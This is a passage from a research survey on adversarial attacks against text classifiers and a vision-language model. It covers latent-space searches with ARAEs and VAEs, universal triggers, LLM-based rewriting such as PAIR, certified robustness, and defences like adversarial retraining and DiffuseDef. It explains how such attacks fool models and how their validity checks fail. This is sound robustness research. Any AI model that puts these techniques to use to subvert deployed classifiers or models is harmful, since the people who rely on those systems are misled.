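The set of sentences that the model can decode within a distance $r$ of the starting point is finite, because the vocabulary and the sentence length are limited. Given a complete list, one could certify robustness over that set by submitting each sentence once, even for a black-box classifier. Proving that the list is complete is the hard part, and would require analyzing the generator and decoder, to which the attacker has full access. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues don't attempt this analysis, and sampling produces only part of the list.

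With fixed network weights and a deterministic decoder, $S_r(x)$ has an exact mathematical definition, but that doesn't guarantee that it contains the right sentences. If the set around "The man is lost in the woods" includes "The man is lost in a bed", a classifier could earn the certificate only by giving both sentences the same label. If the premise contradicts just one of them, one of those labels would be wrong. The certificate would then reward classifier C for keeping the same label when it should change.

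The set also leaves out sentences it should contain, such as paraphrases that are longer than ten words, use a word outside the vocabulary, or have codes far from the original's. It may even leave out the original sentence, if the round trip changes the wording and no nearby vector decodes to it exactly.

Pixel-based neighbourhoods have gaps of this sort too. A certified image classifier typically comes with a proof that its answer stays the same within a small pixel distance of a given image. In experiments on digits, house numbers and faces, Song and colleagues generated images from scratch that bypassed such certified defences and strong adversarial training. The proofs still hold, because a newly generated image needn't be within the certified distance of any image they cover.

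A certificate for the noise space would have the opposite gap. In experiments with small photographs, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that adversaries off the manifold were much closer to the original image than those on it. In Xiao and colleagues' results, the classifier with latent training was right about 97% of the time under latent attack but only 2% under pixel attack. For text, the gap could include misspellings and unusual wordings that the sentence generator never produces.

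For word substitution, Robin Jia and colleagues (2019) obtained real certificates in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Their neighbourhood contains every sentence made by replacing any number of words with similar words from a fixed list. With eight substitutes for each of ten words, that is $9^{10}$ sentences, or about 3.5 billion, too many to test one by one. Instead, the method takes the smallest box at each position that contains the vectors of all the permitted words, then calculates upper and lower bounds on the classifier's scores over those boxes. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. The calculation needs the classifier's weights, and the classifier has to be trained so that the bounds aren't too pessimistic.

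A substitution list can also contain words that change the meaning, and it leaves out paraphrases with a different word order. But anyone can read the list and object to an entry, whereas we have to decode $S_r(x)$ to know what it contains.

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) keeps the idea of a latent neighbourhood but trains the generator on pairs of images, such as the same scene under different lighting. Given an original image, the generator turns each latent vector within a fixed radius into an altered version, and these versions form the neighbourhood. The training pairs thus determine which changes belong in it. A text version could learn from sentences and their human-written paraphrases, whereas the ARAE's training doesn't indicate which changes preserve the meaning.

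## What have later latent-space attacks on text kept and replaced?

The search by Zhengli Zhao and colleagues needs a generative model, a starting point in its latent space, a signal from the target classifier and a way to keep the new sentence close in meaning to the original. Later attacks still move through a latent space but replace most of these components. Of the five later attacks in the table below, one still uses an ARAE and none uses an inverter.

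*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) looks for a single fluent phrase, called a trigger, that makes a classifier fail when placed before many different inputs. (This is Liwei Song, not the Song whose team attacked digit classifiers.) *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to write misclassified film reviews from scratch. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) and *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas, 2024) describe attacks that rewrite an existing text. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) targets models that have to mark the right object in an image, rather than text classifiers,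 by rewriting questions such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?"

| Attack | Generative model | Starting point | Signal from the target | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengli Zhao and colleagues | ARAE | inverter's noise vector | label | short distance in noise space |
| Liwei Song and colleagues | ARAE | random noise vector | gradient | banned sentiment words |
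| Ren and colleagues | conditional variational autoencoder | random vector or encoder's code | gradient, during training only | one discriminator per class |
| Moraffah and Liu | variational autoencoder | encoder's code | class probabilities | similarity score |
| Sooksatra and colleagues | autoencoder | encoder's code | gradient | same class after the round trip |
| Zinkovich and colleagues | autoencoder | encoder's code | accuracy of the marked region | distance penalty, language-model judge |

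### The generative model

Liwei Song's team used an ARAE pretrained on a billion words of English. Their triggers have at most eight words, so the ARAE's difficulty with longer texts hardly matters. The other teams wanted to produce whole reviews, news items or questions, and switched to different models.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder from which one can sample without training a critic. Its encoder turns a text into a mean vector $\mu$ and a vector of spreads $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random vector $z$ drawn from the Gaussian that these describe. Training minimises

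$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_D(x \mid z)\big] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second pulls the distribution for each text towards a standard Gaussian, so a vector drawn from that Gaussian should decode to plausible text. The usual failure is that the decoder learns to predict each word from the preceding ones and ignores $z$. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1 and hid random words from the decoder during training. Their VAE is conditional, so the decoder also receives the class the text should belong to.

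Moraffah and Liu used OPTIMUS, a large VAE with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder, and fine-tuned it on each dataset's training texts. Zinkovich and colleagues used SONAR, a multilingual autoencoder with a billion parameters. SONAR's training includes translation, so the code of a sentence has to work for several languages. Unlike the ARAE's training, this favors codes that represent the meaning rather than the wording.

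A strong encoder doesn't guarantee accurate reconstruction, however. Sooksatra and colleagues combined a pretrained BERT encoder with an LSTM decoder and trained both on AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories. The model reconstructed an item about American cyclists winning Olympic medals as one about Indian cricket, and an appeal for sanctions over a massacre in Burundi as a report of a shooting in Gaza. The team had simultaneously trained a small classifier on the codes to make them represent the category, and in these examples the category was all that the reconstructions preserved.

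### What replaced the inverter

The ARAE needs an inverter because its encoder produces codes, while its random vectors come from a separate noise space. A VAE doesn't need one because its encoder's output is already in the space from which random vectors are drawn. The attacks by Sooksatra and colleagues and by Zinkovich and colleagues perturb the encoder's code instead of sampling from a prior. Image attacks have also used this approach. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a search that starts from the code assigned to a picture by the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

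Starting from the encoder's code removes the inverter's error but not the decoder's. Unlike Zhengli Zhao's team, Sooksatra and colleagues control for part of the decoder's error. They count an attack as successful only if the target classifier puts the unperturbed reconstruction in the same category as the original and the perturbed version in a different one. But this control compares only categories, so an adversary can pass even if it is a variation on a different news story from the original.

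Liwei Song and colleagues have no original sentence to stay near, so they start from random noise vectors. A gradient search can move such a vector to places where the generator has had no training and the decoder produces nonsense. To limit this, they use projected gradient descent. In this report's letters, with $t = D(G(z))$ for the trigger and $[t; x]$ for the trigger followed by an input, each step is

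$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big[\,z + \eta\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}\big(f([t; x]),\, y\big)\big].$$

The gradient points in the direction that increases the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the correct label $y$. The projection $\Pi$ leaves the vector unchanged if it is within a distance of 10 of its starting point, and otherwise moves it straight back toward that point until it is 10 away.

This is a loose limit. If the noise vectors have 100 numbers, as in the original ARAE, a typical one has a length of about 10 and almost none exceeds 13, but the permitted ball contains vectors with lengths up to 20. The radius is also roughly 40 to 80 times the average distances that Zhengli Zhao's team reported for text. It keeps out the most extreme vectors without keeping the search in familiar territory, so much of the fluency probably comes from the final selection. The team ran the search from 256 starting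 points and ranked the resulting triggers by

$$\text{classifier accuracy} + 0.05 \times \text{GPT-2 loss per token},$$

where lower is better. If accuracy is a fraction, a trigger whose loss is higher by 1 has to reduce accuracy by another five percentage points to keep its rank.

### The search signal

Zhengli Zhao's search uses only whether the target model's label has changed. Most later latent-space attacks use gradients instead, so they need access to the model's internals. They also have to pass a gradient through a choice of words, a problem the ARAE's training avoids. Liwei Song's team and Ren's team both handle this with versions of the Gumbel-Softmax method.

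Liwei Song and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on film reviews from SST and a stronger entailment model, ESIM, trained on SNLI. They compared their triggers with those of Wallace and colleagues (2019), who chose words by gradient without regard to fluency. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy with eight-word triggers.

| Inputs | No trigger | Liwei Song and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
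|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 8.55% | 2.85% |
| Entailment pairs | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 3.26% | 0.00% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.83% | 26.78% | 23.02% |

The fluent triggers are somewhat weaker but look more natural. When people compared one trigger of each kind, they chose the ARAE's as more natural 78% of the time. When they judged texts separately, they rated 44% of those with an ARAE trigger as natural, compared with 23% for the other attack and 83% for unaltered text. The attacker doesn't always need the target's gradient, since triggers found with the LSTM also lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

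Ren and colleagues use the gradient earlier, to train the generator itself to produce texts that the target, a convolutional network called TextCNN, misclassifies. After training, generating a text takes no search or queries. The model can also rewrite a given review. TextCNN misclassified the rewrites of 87.1% of short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8% of longer ones from IMDB, slightly more than with TextBugger, an attack that misspells or replaces words. Each rewrite took 0.014 seconds.

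Sooksatra and colleagues take a single step with the fast gradient sign method, changing every number in the code by 0.05. They describe their work as the first to apply a white-box attack to the latent representation of a text, but Liwei Song's team had already run a gradient search in the ARAE's noise space. Against an LSTM that classified 90% of AG News items correctly, the attack succeeded for about 15% of world news and 33% of science and technology news. The most common change was from sport to world news, at 27.7%, and no sports item became business news. The team tried only this one-step method, and more steps might have raised these figures.

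#### Probabilities instead of labels

Moraffah and Liu keep the black-box setting but let the attacker see the probability of each class. They encode the text as $z$ and learn which direction to move it in by natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that estimates a gradient from samples. The search draws 20 perturbations $\delta_i$ from a Gaussian with mean $m$, decodes each $z + \delta_i$, and submits the resulting texts. Each text gets a loss $L_i$, which is high if the classifier is still confident of the correct label or the text has moved far from the original in meaning. With a spread of 1, the estimated gradient is

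$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} L_i\,(\delta_i - m).$$

Moving $m$ against this gradient shifts it towards perturbations with low losses, so even failed attempts help direct the next round. The search runs for at most 50 rounds, or 1,000 queries. Moraffah and Liu don't report the average number of queries, but even this maximum is below the estimated 1,200 to 2,600 that iterative search needs for a ten-word hypothesis without a cache.

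They also compared their attack with Zhengli Zhao's method, which they call the GAN-based attack. Against BERT, their attack succeeded on 81.2% of AG News items, 62.2% of IMDB reviews and 66.9% of Yelp reviews. The GAN-based attack succeeded on 70.2%, 44.6% and 38.6%, and its texts were less similar to the originals. Results were similar against two other classifiers, RoBERTa and XLNet.

This is weak evidence about the inverter. Moraffah and Liu ran OpenAttack's code with its pretrained weights. Only the SNLI version of that code uses an inverter, and that version is limited to short hypotheses. They don't explain which version they applied to news items and to reviews of several hundred words, or how they applied it. In one place they credit the GAN-based attack to Alzantot and colleagues, who are known for an unrelated word-substitution attack.

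Their comparison of search signals is more informative, because it holds the generative model fixed. The table gives success rates against BERT.

| Signal | VAE, AG News | VAE, IMDB | GAN, AG News | GAN, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 40.1% | 62.9% | 38.9% |
| Labels | 75.4% | 45.9% | 70.2% | 44.6% |
| Probabilities, to pick the best candidate | 77.3% | 52.3% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
| Probabilities, with NES | 81.2% | 62.2% | – | – |

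When both models used only labels, the VAE led the GAN by 5.2 points on AG News and 1.3 on IMDB. Most of the advantage on IMDB therefore came from the probabilities, not from the newer generative model.

In the top row, random perturbations of the VAE's code, with no search, changed BERT's answer for 69% of news items. Even the simple LSTM in the experiments by Sooksatra and colleagues gets 90% of ordinary AG News items right, so a faithful paraphrase should rarely fool BERT. The high rate suggests that many of the decoded texts weren't faithful. Moraffah and Liu state that they left out the similarity penalty here, which might explain the rate, but their NES figures are identical to those in the main results, where the penalty applies.

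Zinkovich and colleagues also learn a Gaussian around the encoder's code, using proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update of the distribution small. They guide the search by the overlap between the region that the target model marks and the correct region. Overlap falls gradually, so a rewording that nearly worked scores differently from one that had no effect.

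### How the attacks check the meaning

The reported accuracies for universal triggers overstate the number of mistakes. A phrase placed before a hypothesis usually adds a claim. A premise can entail "There are children present" without entailing a hypothesis that also reports a traffic accident. A classifier that stops answering "entailment" is right in that case, so 0% accuracy on entailment pairs isn't necessarily a failure.

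The contradiction pairs are a fairer test because adding a claim to a hypothesis that the premise already rules out doesn't change the correct label. ESIM's accuracy on these pairs fell from about 80% to 27%, which shows a real weakness. For film reviews, Liwei Song and colleagues barred the search from using words on a sentiment list, but a phrase can suggest a mood without them. They asked human raters about the text's naturalness but not about its label.

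In the student project *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (May 2026), Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues tried to make triggers natural without the ARAE. They returned to Wallace and colleagues' word-by-word method and added a filter for common part-of-speech sequences and a penalty for text to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. Three-word triggers reduced accuracy on SST to 4% for positive reviews and 12% for negative ones.

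However, Arockiaraj and colleagues didn't exclude sentiment words, and their triggers openly praise or condemn. A favourable review that opens with a condemnation is mixed at best, so the classifier's new answer isn't clearly wrong. In one of their own baselines, repeating a single negative adjective three times cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%. Their more useful addition is a defence. They repeatedly generated triggers and retrained the classifier on reviews that contained them, which raised its accuracy under attack from 3% to 49% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary reviews. (The abstract gives 12% as the starting figure.)

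Ren and colleagues measured the effect of checking that a generated text matches its intended label. They trained a separate network, called a discriminator, for each class to tell real reviews of that class from generated ones. The generator had to produce reviews that the discriminator for the intended class accepted as real but the target classifier mislabeled. They then read 100 generated texts for each setting and counted a text as valid if people would assign it to the intended class but the target classifier didn't.

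| Dataset | Discriminators | Fooled the target | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator mostly learned to write reviews of the wrong class. When the task was to generate a positive review that the target would classify as negative, it could use negative words. This model's success rate was slightly higher than that of the model with discriminators, but at least four fifths of its apparent successes weren't valid. The discriminators only partly solve the problem, and unlike the ARAE, they require labelled training data.

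Moraffah and Liu rely on an automatic measure of similarity, BERTScore, which they include in their loss. It matches each word of the original with the closest word in the new text by comparing vectors that depend on context. A heavier penalty made the texts more similar but the attack less successful. They report no human labels, so we cannot tell how many of their successful attacks caused the classifier to make a mistake.

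Zinkovich and colleagues penalise distance from the original code during the search, then have a language model judge whether each result is a valid paraphrase. They tested several judges on 310 pairs that people had labelled. With a simple prompt from earlier research, Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of the texts it accepted were valid. With a more detailed prompt and two additional filters, the figures were 85% and 67%, the best balance the team found, so about a third of the accepted texts were still invalid. The evaluation then picks the accepted text that harms the target model most. This could favour invalid paraphrases, because a question with a different meaning should lead the model to mark a different object.

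### Rewriting without a latent space

A pretrained language model can also propose changes to the text itself. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, hide three consecutive words of a text and let BERT suggest two to four words in their place. Each candidate gets a score that penalises unnatural wording, low similarity to the original and a classifier that is still right. A candidate with a higher score replaces the current text. One with a lower score replaces it with probability

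$$\exp\big(\text{new score} - \text{old score}\big),$$

which lets the search accept a change that only pays off in combination with a later one. Every ten rounds, a rollback step, which the team added in 2022, undoes each edit that the misclassification doesn't depend on. In one example, the classifier's answer for a news item about falsified DNA tests went from technology to business when "private lab" became "bio testing company".

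A latent search has no equivalent of the rollback because each noise vector decodes to a complete sentence. The search can't restore "on stage" while keeping the word that fooled the classifier. However, Xu and colleagues' attack can take 10,000 queries, not counting the rollback, because it rewrites 50 copies of a text in parallel for up to 200 rounds. It ends sooner if half the copies fool the classifier.

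Against BERT, their attack succeeded on 54.1% of AG News items, counting only results with a similarity of at least 0.95 according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. TextFooler's success rate was 16.8% under the same condition. The VAE attack by Moraffah and Liu has a success rate of 81.2% on the same dataset, but its average similarity, measured with the same encoder, is only 0.72. The two teams trained their own BERT classifiers, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows how much closer the direct rewrites stay to the original. Xu's team also had people check whether the rewritten texts still belonged to the original class. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.99 for AG News, 0.85 for film reviews, 0.89 for question types and 0.76 for hate speech.

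*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) replaces the whole original text. The method first identifies the words that most influenced the classifier's answer, using either its gradients or its predictions on altered inputs. GPT-2 then writes a new text from those words and a reversed label. The targets were a RoBERTa classifier for hate speech and a DeBERTa classifier for entailment. Workers judged whether 150 texts from each method were coherent, well formed and likely written by a human. They also determined the correct labels, so the success rates below depend on these judgments as well as the classifiers' predictions.

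| Attack | Natural, hate speech | Successful, hate speech | Natural, entailment | Successful, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 57% | 57% |
| HotFlip (gradient-based word replacement) | 27% | 30% | 64% | 33% |
| NaturalAdversaries, from predictions | 67% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| NaturalAdversaries, from gradients | 73% | 21% | 89% | 27% |

The new texts were more natural but often less adversarial, especially compared with TextFooler's. The gap was smaller against classifiers the attacks hadn't targeted. On entailment, 43% of the texts built from predictions fooled an unseen BERT model, compared with 46% of TextFooler's. Gabriel and colleagues also fine-tuned the hate speech classifier on 150 adversaries from each method. The gradient-based texts helped most, raising the classifier's score on a separate test from 55.0 to 56.7, while TextFooler's raised it to 55.6.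 For entailment, fine-tuning made almost no difference.

Zinkovich and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between latent search and language-model rewriting. Their baselines include Qwen3-32B and PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a text in response to the target's output. They report up to twice the success rate of earlier methods on two datasets, with exceptions for two of the target models. PAIR's rewrites sometimes read like riddles, such as one that replaced "the sauce" with a long description of a fluid component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. A latent search with a distance penalty is less prone to this because it starts from a short query and stays near that query's latent code. But the higher success rate depends on a judge that wrongly accepts many paraphrases, and the targets aren't text classifiers, so the advantage may not carry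 over to sentiment or entailment.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Among recent attacks, *SPARTA* is closest to the original idea of searching around a sentence's code. A search of arXiv for work on the ARAE since 2024 found no new attack that uses one. The search didn't cover inverters in general, so a recent attack may still use an inverter with a different generative model. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), a review, still lists the ARAE among methods for generating text and describes it as a combination of a GAN and a VAE.

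Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, would be an obvious replacement for the ARAE. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a June 2026 survey, describes an early diffusion-based attack by Qiu and colleagues. They trained a diffusion model on text embeddings together with a substitute classifier, and relied on the resulting texts to fool other classifiers too. The survey gives no success rate for the attack. It calls this line of research "essentially uncultivated" and notes that nobody has published a follow-up with a modern diffusion model that works directly on words.

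Researchers have also used diffusion for defence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, insert a diffusion layer between a classifier's encoder and its output layer. The layer adds noise to a text's internal representation and removes it in several steps. The classifier then averages several cleaned versions. They report that this method withstands common black-box and white-box attacks better than earlier defences.

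Other recent attacks on classifiers still edit words. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) introduces GAversary, which evolves word substitutions. In the paper's AG News example, "Congress" becomes "Senate", "final frontier" becomes "ultimate frontier", and the other words are unchanged.
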